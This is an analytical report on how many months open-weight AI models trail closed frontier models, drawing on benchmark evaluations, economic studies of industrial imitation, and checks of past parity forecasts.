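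UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and the results are an early sign of the gap, though their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the gap in months. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can produce working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most severe kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

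For the two open models that several evaluators tested, the gaps line up as follows.

| Who measured, and on what | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less, on coding |
| yaroslavvb, from the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, one long simulated attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
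| CAISI, all fields together | 8 months | 6 months |

The gap is wider on tests that the developer did not choose and on those with long tasks or unpublished questions. Averaging the column would combine figures that measure different things. The gaps in the bottom rows are closer to what a user with unfamiliar work would notice.

### Public tests understate the gap

WeirdML's maintainers also compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, to measure how much the secrecy of a test matters. They usually set a threshold every five percentage points. About 110 intervals gave a current gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap almost twofold.

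The most likely explanation is that open developers train more directly for public tests, either by using similar tasks in training or by failing to keep the test questions out of their training data. The same analysts suspect, though they have no data to show it, that the gap in real work is even larger, because closed developers learn more from paying customers and worry less about test scores.

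Hosting quality could account for some of the difference. Testers with private questions often won't send them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they use a copy of the open model hosted by another company that promises not to store data. These companies sometimes run the model with small, hard-to-spot faults that lower its scores. Such faults would mostly affect results on private tests, where open models do look worse.

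CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud machines it controlled, then checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It still found gaps of eight and six months, respectively, so bad hosting can't be the main reason for gaps of that size.

The private tests have other flaws. OpenAI has had access to parts of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers send the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles through closed companies' services. Both could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, also made the first judgment on which intervals to keep, and the analysts overruled it in several cases. The private-test figure of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high, but CAISI's figure of six months for GLM-5.2 is still above Epoch AI's headline figure of four.

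The gap between open and closed models on both kinds of test was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two kinds of test share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real.

### Do catch-up times halve?

SemiAnalysis reached a very different conclusion in August 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras. They argue that each era opens with a closed model that jumps ahead, after which rivals work out the advance and close the gap. They claim that in each new era, open models take half as long to catch up as in the one before.

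They scored each era on its own tests, because benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum. For early scaling (2022 to 2024) they used GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover school arithmetic, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. For the reasoning era (2024 to 2025) they used harder tests, including the AIME mathematics exam and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised questions. For the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, they used Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, 𝜏³-banking and DeepSWE. They ran most of the tests themselves, set the era's best result on each test to 100, and averaged the tests with equal weight.

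In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on this scale and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the second era, R1 trailed by 12.1 points. The table gives the time open models took to catch up with the model that began each era. The last column is that time divided by the average interval between leading closed releases, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 213, 120 and 51 days in the three eras.

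| Era | Closed model to catch | Open model that caught it | Months | Closed release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama-3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16 to 17 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Agentic, other candidate | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | 3.7 |

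The lag in months falls by about half from each era to the next if the third era starts with Opus 4.5. If it starts with GPT-5.2, the second drop is less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the agentic era from it, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Three eras give only two drops, so whether the pattern holds depends on this one choice.

The first era's lag is just as sensitive to the choice of dates and models. The count starts in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to other developers. Starting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would make the lag almost 20 months. In the same era, DeepSeek V3 caught up with GPT-4o in 7.5 months, less than the reasoning era's 8.5, though Cloutier and colleagues accepted a score of 94.1 against 95.5 as a match.

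Changing the tests between eras is reasonable for ranking models, but it weakens comparisons of catch-up times because open developers will catch up quickly on tests they can easily practise for. Cloutier and colleagues concede that developers can practise for public benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite than Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released only about five weeks earlier, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Taken literally, the composite implies a gap of about five weeks in the same month that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind on cyber tasks.

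The last column of the table allows another reading. Closed developers now release models about four times as often as in the first era, so they release about three more in the 4.8 months a follower takes to match one. By that count, open models are no closer than in 2023. Closed developers may also vary how long they hold back finished models, which affects every gap between release dates. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, and estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, so they don't think longer safety testing explains the recent short gaps.

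Other evidence supports a fall in the gap since 2023 but not continued halving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. In yaroslavvb's comparison, the gap fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent models, though the index uses benchmarks that suit today's models and rank older ones less reliably. Epoch AI's average was flat or slightly up, and the gap on the 17 benchmarks has grown since early 2025. The newest era is also susceptible to the truncation bias described earlier, because only gaps that have already closed are counted.

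Both findings can be true, because open developers may be matching the first model of each era sooner while closed developers release faster, keeping the average gap about the same. If the time to match halved again, it would fall to 2.4 months, less than the three-month training run in Ho's example. The trend would therefore soon have to slow unless followers could add the advance to models they already had.

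### What a capability gap says about one method

The time a follower takes to match a benchmark score can differ greatly from the time it takes to copy any one method. DeepSeek had a working counterpart to o1 after 2.3 months, so a forecaster who read SemiAnalysis's 8.5 months as a replication lag would have predicted a wait nearly four times too long.

An open developer can also trail without lacking any published method. Z.ai invented index sharing and had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention by the time it released GLM-5.2, but the model was still six months behind on CAISI's tests. Something else held it back, perhaps computing power, training data or methods that closed developers haven't disclosed, but the score doesn't show which.

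The gap puts a loose limit on how much secret methods can matter. If closed developers kept finding important methods that took rivals two years to copy, and rivals couldn't make up the loss in other ways, open models would fall steadily further behind. Instead, the gap has stayed within about four to ten months since 2025, so followers must be copying the most valuable advances within roughly that time or making up for them through distillation, better data or larger models. Small secret advantages could last much longer without showing up in these figures.

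A test that responds strongly to one method is more useful than a composite score for estimating when a developer copied that method. In late 2024, a jump on the AIME like the one R1 made during training would have been a good hint that another developer had found the same approach, but not proof, because distillation can also raise AIME scores.

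## How fast rivals copied innovations in other industries

The first open developer to copy a published AI method usually takes roughly six months to a year, about as long as American manufacturers in the 1980s took to copy an ordinary unpatented product. Manufacturers took one to three years to copy major innovations, while rivals matched OpenAI's o1 and came close to AlphaFold 2 much sooner. Economists got the manufacturing figures by questioning companies, so the figures also cover advances that firms tried to keep secret, which AI model release records leave out. But the studies timed different things, and only some of their figures are comparable with an adoption lag.

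### How soon rivals found out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A company with a three-year project could therefore expect its rivals to hear of it well before the launch.

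In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research scored highest, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. Taking a rival's product apart scored 4.8 for products but only 4.1 for processes, which stay inside the factory. Hiring away the rival's researchers scored about 4.

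Publications also scored about 4. According to *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), engineers typically can't find the know-how they need in print because much of it is very specialised and unpublished. They can develop it themselves, which can be slow and expensive, or ask other specialists, who often work for competitors.

### What copying cost and how long it took

Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first measurements of imitation in 1981, and Mansfield summarises them in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much copying would cost and how long it would take. The cost included everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to market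 the product, and the time ran from the start of the imitator's research to when its product went on sale.

On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about half of the products, copying took either less than 40% of the time the original had taken or more time than the original. Copying cost at least as much as the original innovation for about one product in seven, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

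Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. A patent would have made two unpatented products cheaper and quicker to copy, because it would have required the innovator to disclose secret information.

Levin and colleagues asked managers in each industry how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows the number of industries by median answer for unpatented innovations.

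| Unpatented innovation | Under 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical new product | 18 | 67 | 39 | 5 |
| Typical new process | 8 | 66 | 47 | 8 |
| Major new product | 3 | 22 | 89 | 15 |
| Major new process | 2 | 20 | 84 | 23 |

In two thirds of the 129 industries, managers estimated that rivals could duplicate a typical new product within a year, but in only a fifth did they estimate this for a major one. Managers usually thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten a typical one.

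These are opinions about what is normal in an industry, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and colleagues also surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities, so they heard from few start-ups.

### When competitors entered, and when everybody had the technique

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations and measured the time from each product's commercial introduction to when competitors began to enter the market. This lag averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986.

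Truncation bias could also affect the later figure. By the earlier formula for truncated averages, if the true average had stayed at 33 years, companies had launched their products evenly between 1967 and 1986, and the data stopped in 1986, the observed average would have been roughly six years. Agarwal and Gort's figure is well below six years, so competitors probably did enter sooner, though perhaps not ten times sooner.

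Techniques took much longer to reach a whole industry. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied how quickly firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing took up twelve important innovations. Mansfield later wrote that it generally took more than ten years after a technique's first commercial use for all the major firms to begin using it. Firms adopted a technique sooner when it was more profitable, and the size of the investment also affected how soon they adopted it. Large firms and firms that spent heavily on research were usually quicker to adopt.

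### Which figure matches which AI lag

| Measure in other industries | Result | Nearest AI quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Time until rivals know how a new product or process works | About a year | One step of a replication lag |
| Imitator's time from first research to sale | 70% of the innovator's time | An adoption lag without the wait before work begins |
| Time a competitor needs to duplicate an innovation | 6 to 12 months if typical, 1 to 3 years if major | An adoption or replication lag for a developer that has decided to copy |
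| Time until all major firms use a technique | Over 10 years | A typical-adopter lag, but counted to the last firm instead of the middle one |
| Time until competitors begin to enter a market | 33 years, later 3.4 | A lead, with reservations |

None of these measures is exactly an adoption lag, which includes any time before copying starts. For example, counted from Moonshot's paper on Kimi Delta Attention, Upstage took 98% as long to release a model with the method as Moonshot took to release its own flagship. Mansfield's ratio would also include Moonshot's research before the paper and leave out any time before Upstage began work, so it must be below 0.98 and could easily be near his average of 0.70.

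Agarwal and Gort's interval is the closest measure of a pioneer's lead, but it ends when a competitor enters the market, even with a much worse product, so the pioneer may stay ahead long afterward. They also studied major product innovations, whereas a new AI model is usually a better version of something rivals already sell. Their average of 3.4 years is therefore a poor base rate for how long one AI model stays the best.

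### What firms said protected them

Levin and colleagues also asked managers to rate, again from 1 to 7, how well different methods protected an innovation's competitive advantage. For new products, sales and service scored 5.6, a head start 5.4 and moving quickly down the learning curve (gaining from experience before rivals do) 5.1, while patents scored 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For new processes, a head start ranked first, at 5.1, and secrecy (4.3) scored higher than patents (3.5). Processes are easier to hide than products because firms want customers to see their new products but have no such reason to show anyone their processes.

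A closed developer's training methods are processes in this sense, so the higher secrecy score is the relevant one.

Industries where copying took longer did not rate a head start much more highly. Correlations between copying time and the rated value of a head start were mostly insignificant and never reached 0.15. Levin and colleagues point out that a head start can pay off even when copying is quick and cheap. A short adoption lag between AI developers is therefore weak evidence that the inventor earned little from its method.

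The economist David Teece gave the standard explanation in 1986. He argued that an innovator's profits depend on appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability here means how well the innovator controls the knowledge behind the innovation. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to turn the innovation into something customers will buy, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin, although their formulation patents expired more than twenty years ago.

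Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) apply Teece's scheme to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They consider patents nearly useless for protecting the underlying models, partly because much of the work may be too abstract to patent and partly because the field moves faster than patent offices. They think secrecy protects developers better, since people learn much of the skill of training a model by trial and error. They compare this with genetic engineering, where for years newcomers had to learn by working alongside the pioneers.

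One argument that secrecy won't hold for long rests mainly on a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. By the end of that year, close to 30% of the language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. This is good evidence that outsiders will use a strong model if they can get it. It is weaker evidence of how soon they can copy a secret method, because they had the finished weights and didn't need to know how Meta had trained them.

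Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few large companies to dominate through complementary assets. They list computing power, systems for delivering models to users, safety work, benchmarks, training data, and feedback from having many users, which could make a lead grow. Open models have stayed within about four to ten months of closed ones since 2025, but this doesn't refute a prediction about market structure, because a rival can match a model and still lack the customers.

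Most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from its newest models, which suggests that a head start matters a good deal. If customers stayed mainly for the company's service or brand, it would not obviously need new models to keep them. The evidence is weak, though, because loyal customers who switch to the newest model would produce the same figure.

### Are AI lags unusually short?

The median time to first adoption was about seven months for the eight ordinary published methods compared earlier. That is within the range managers most often gave for copying a typical unpatented product or process. The estimate for a conspicuous, undisclosed pretraining method is also about seven months.

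The famous cases of copying in AI look fast. DeepSeek had a working counterpart to o1 after 2.3 months, and academics nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in about six months. Only 3 of the 129 industries reported that duplicating a major unpatented product takes less than six months. Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3, which looks ordinary for a major innovation.

Part of the difference comes from counting the fastest of many rivals, whereas the managers described how long a competitor would normally need. Under the constant-rate model used earlier, if eight rivals each had a median copying time of two years, the median time to the first copy would be three months. The model exaggerates this effect because it allows for a major product to be copied within a few days, which nobody can do.

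Copying in AI can also be cheap. Ben Cottier estimates that Meta spent 0.12 times as much on computing to replicate GPT-3 as OpenAI spent to train it, while Mansfield and his colleagues found a cost ratio of 0.65 in other industries. Without Meta's newer chips the ratio might have reached 0.73, so most of the saving may have come from waiting for better hardware. Retrofits can also be cheaper in AI, since no steel company could upgrade a finished rolling mill as cheaply as DeepSeek turned its base model into R1.

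Publishing probably shortens AI lags as well. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast ideas travel between companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology from the same companies. If publishing explained the whole difference, secrecy would lengthen a lag by 45%. That would raise the 7.4-month median for methods that needed a new model to almost eleven months if they were unpublished. This adjustment is crude because companies can cite an idea without adopting it, and science and technology differ in more than whether they are published.

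Mansfield's leak times also help estimate the lag for a useful method that its developer never mentions and outsiders don't notice, a case for which AI has almost no data. If rivals learn how the method works after about a year and then need three months to train a model, the lag is about fifteen months, or longer if they test the method first. Manufacturers could often buy a rival's product and take it apart, which nobody can do with a closed model. AI researchers may make up for some of that by changing employers often, but no one has measured how much knowledge they take with them.

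## Forecasts of catching up and how they turned out

Forecasters have gone most clearly wrong by assuming that a shrinking gap would keep shrinking until it closed. In mid-2026, one forecast made this way had open models matching closed ones on 3 December, but at the end of November closed models still held the top two places on the same index. A simpler assumption, that open developers take about seven months to match a new closed model, has worked better since 2025. Few forecasts include both a method and a date, so only a handful can be checked.

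### A gap of zero on 3 December

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated the backward-looking gap for each month using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and his line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

Dborin himself doubted the result. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured, and the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. Most of the progress had come in coding, where the gap fell from 15 months to one or two. The gap had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

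He was right to doubt it. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best open model of the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 55 in late October, which put it fourth, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so the 55 and the 65 are not comparable.

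The line came closer when the gap is measured in months. Claude Opus 5.5, apparently the first closed model to score 55 or more on that version of the index, came out on 22 September. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro by 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap was 1.1 months at the announcement and 1.4 months at the planned release of the weights, down from 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. If no better open model comes out, the gap will grow to 2.4 months by 3 December.

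A straight line can also continue past zero. Dborin's line would put open models ahead if extended into 2027, and their developers would then have no one ahead of them to copy.

The index itself can also change. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from 30 April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. By June their scores were 43 and 55, according to LeMagIT's *GLM 5.2*. The gap had doubled to 12 points, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

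### Earlier and later dates for parity

Open models had nearly closed the gap before. Mozilla estimated that closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and 0.5 in August, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Extending that trend in a straight line would have closed the gap within weeks and put open models six points ahead by February 2025. The gap was actually close to zero that month, thanks to DeepSeek-R1, and then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models moved ahead.

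Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Its evidence was that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But September scores on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, put the best American model of mid-March ten points ahead of the best Chinese one. Stanford's conclusion depended on the measure used and was a poor guide to the following months.

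Mozilla's later figures imply another date. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes its September estimate, based on the length of task that models can complete half the time. Open models trailed by 4.4 months, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, and the 4.4 months is a backward-looking gap, open models would draw level after

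(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 10.7 months,

or in July 2027. If it is a forward-looking gap, the date moves to December 2027. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, made no such forecast, and the calculation has the same weakness as Dborin's line.

### Kimi K3 and its two gaps

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its scores revived the claim that Chinese models had caught up. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

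In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured the gap on two indices. On each, Kimi K3 scored between two older American models. The estimated gap is shorter when counted from the release of the higher-scoring model than from the release of the lower-scoring one.

| Index | Gap from neighbouring models | Gap from fitted trend lines | When the Chinese line overtakes |
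|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months | Late 2027 |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months | Never |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests. Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on the FrontierMath problems.

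Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated its ECI in two ways. Converting its Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. Fitting the few benchmark results available gave 155.5, which scaling01 considered more accurate and used to calculate the gap. By 1 September, Epoch AI had scored the model at 157.3, slightly closer to the converted score. Kimi K3 still fell between the same two American models, so the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The interpolated gap fell only from 5.3 months to 4.9.

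Early scores therefore measured the gap on one index to within half a month, but the choice of index changed the gap by more than three months. The ECI figure may be too low, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open developers tune their models to benchmarks.

### A date for matching Claude Mythos Preview

The same analysis also forecasts when Chinese models will catch up. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. Extending straight lines through the scores of Chinese models gave three dates for reaching that level.

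| Line fitted to | Reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese model at each date | 7 March 2027 | 11 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

These dates contradict one another, because a Moonshot model that reached 161 in December would also be the best Chinese model. The two-and-a-half-month difference comes only from the choice of models to fit. Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, and scaling01 concedes that singling them out may introduce selection bias.

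Epoch AI's September scores predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its ECI score can be roughly estimated. Kimi K3's gap was 3.4 to 3.8 months longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. Adding that difference to K3.1 Pro's 1.1-month gap on the Artificial Analysis index puts it level with the best closed models of late May to mid-June, which score between 161.7 and 162.5 on the ECI. By this estimate, Moonshot had probably reached the target by 24 October, 6.6 months after Mythos Preview and two weeks before the start of the forecast's interval.

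But the estimate is based on one earlier model, and K3.1 Pro may have improved most on the kind of tests that the Artificial Analysis index emphasises. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Kimi K3 scored 13%.

Z.ai's forecast is harder to check. The company announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claimed it matches models with two to three trillion parameters, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). But Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai launched it without benchmark results. Z.ai also says a significantly larger model will be ready soon, well within the interval.

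A forecast about Chinese models also differs from a forecast about open ones. Z.ai will publish GLM-5.4's weights only after safety work, and has given no date. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of the downloadable K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own test on recently discovered software flaws, the downloadable version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the original. The downloadable version is therefore weaker, at least on cyber tasks, than the one that came fourth in October.

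### What Cottier expected in 2022

Based on his study of GPT-3, Ben Cottier expected models of about GPT-3's ability to spread faster. Others had gained access to such models mainly through replication followed by open publication, but he thought this might not remain the main route for stronger ones.

His first expectation proved correct. Meta reported in February 2023 that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the end of the year, twenty downloadable models from ten developers in Epoch AI's table had scored at least as high as that model.

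Cottier's second expectation has not held up so far. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4's score after 16.3 months, compared with 23 months for the first replication of GPT-3. Meta published the model's weights, as DeepSeek later did with R1. It is hard to judge precisely how accurate Cottier's expectations were, because the two lags are based on different definitions of a match and he gave no dates or numbers.

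### Three rules on past cases

A forecaster could have applied three simple rules on the day a closed model came out. The constant-lag rule assumes that open developers will take as long as they took in the last finished case. The halving rule, based on SemiAnalysis's claim about successive eras, assumes half that time. The trend rule divides the points still missing by the open record's gain over the previous twelve months. For GPT-5, the open record stood at 144.8 and had risen 15.8 points in a year, so

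(150 − 144.8) ÷ 15.8 × 12 = 4.0 months.

| Closed model | First open model to match its score | Actual | Constant lag | Halving lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 months | 16.3 | 8.2 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 months | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.9 months | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

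The three rules have average errors of between 3.2 and 3.5 months, too close for three cases to show which rule is best. The constant-lag rule made one big error, when open developers sped up after GPT-4, and was then off by less than a month in the other two cases. The halving rule correctly predicted that speed-up but then predicted another that didn't happen. The comparison also makes all three rules look more accurate than they should, because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in 2026.

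A longer list of models supports the constant lag. Ten closed models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and February 2026, and five open models caught up with all of them.

| Open model | Closed models it was the first to match, with the time taken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini, 4.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | o1, 7.2; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | o3, 9.4; o3-pro, 7.6 |
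| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5, 8.0; GPT-5 Pro, 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 7.9; GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1; GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.3 |

The median time to match a closed model is 7.2 months. The average was 6.5 months for the first five closed models and 6.9 for the last five, so the time to match did not shrink. Three later record-holders were still unmatched on 1 September, including GPT-5.4 Pro after 5.9 months. Leaving them out makes the recent average a little too short.

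These times are longer than the four-month average backward-looking gap that Epoch AI reported for early 2026. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for ties. The rest arises because a new open model usually scores somewhat higher than the closed model it has just matched, which shortens the backward-looking gap.

Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of rule matters. Seven of the ten lags had ended by its launch, and the median of those seven was also 7.2 months.

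| Rule applied on 7 April 2026 | Months | Predicted match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of SemiAnalysis's latest catch-up time | 2.4 | 19 June 2026 | Wrong |
| Epoch AI's average backward-looking gap | 4 | 7 August 2026 | Wrong |
| Median of finished cases | 7.2 | 12 November 2026 | Close, if K3.1 Pro reached 161 |
| scaling01's line for Moonshot | 8.6 | 23 December 2026 | Two months late, if K3.1 Pro reached 161 |

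SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI published their figures after April, and neither presented them as forecasts of this kind. No open model scored above 157.3 in Epoch AI's September scores, so both early dates had passed without a match. If Epoch AI scores K3.1 Pro well below 161, the median rule will have failed too, and scaling01's December date will depend on a model that Moonshot has not yet released.

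## How long a developer's lead lasts

Since early 2024, a new AI model has typically held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead much longer by replacing its own best model, and closed developers as a group have stayed roughly seven months ahead of open ones. Fast copying has not ended either kind of lead, because a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead however quickly rivals adopt its latest idea.

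### Who held first place

Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score at each point from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Of the 17 models that have led since, starting with Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Some of these changes at the top were tiny. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by half a point, though the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, but says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

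The seven-week figure also applies to individual models, and a developer keeps its lead when one of its own models replaces another at the top, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Grouping Epoch AI's leading models by company gives much longer runs in the lead.

| Company in first place | From | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
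| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 70 |
| Google | 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |

OpenAI regained first place on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. The company had led for 480 of the previous 539 days (89%), although none of its models had led for more than 98 days.

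A lead over open developers lasts longer than a lead over closed ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5's score after 103 days, while GLM-5.1, the first open model to match that score, took 243. The shorter lag is more useful to a company estimating when it will lose customers to an equally good rival, and the longer one to a government worried about what anyone can download.

### The gap in points and the lag in months

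In the simplest model of a lead, the follower always stays the same number of months behind. If the leader's score at time t is C(t), the follower's score is C(t − L), where L is the lag. If the leader gains g points a month,

gap = C(t) − C(t − L) = g × L.

Suppose the lag is four months and the leader gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. The follower is then 5 points behind. If the leader's pace doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points. This takes four months, because the follower spends that time repeating the leader's earlier, slower progress. Judging by scores alone, an observer would conclude that the follower was losing ground, even though its lag in months had not changed.

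Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. With a constant lag of seven months, that change alone would have widened the gap from 4.7 points to 8.8.

### Unequal computing power

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who works on open models, puts their lag at a steady six months or so. He writes that many people would have expected the gap to grow, because the top three American companies can spend much more on research. He suggests that capability may rise only with the logarithm of computing power, so that each further step takes several times as much computing power as the last. This could explain why a leader with far more computing power does not pull further ahead.

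ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this idea to Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open models but also some closed ones. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The think tank IFP estimates that an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lag is about seven. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the lag by about 6.5 months, though it had little evidence to calibrate that figure.

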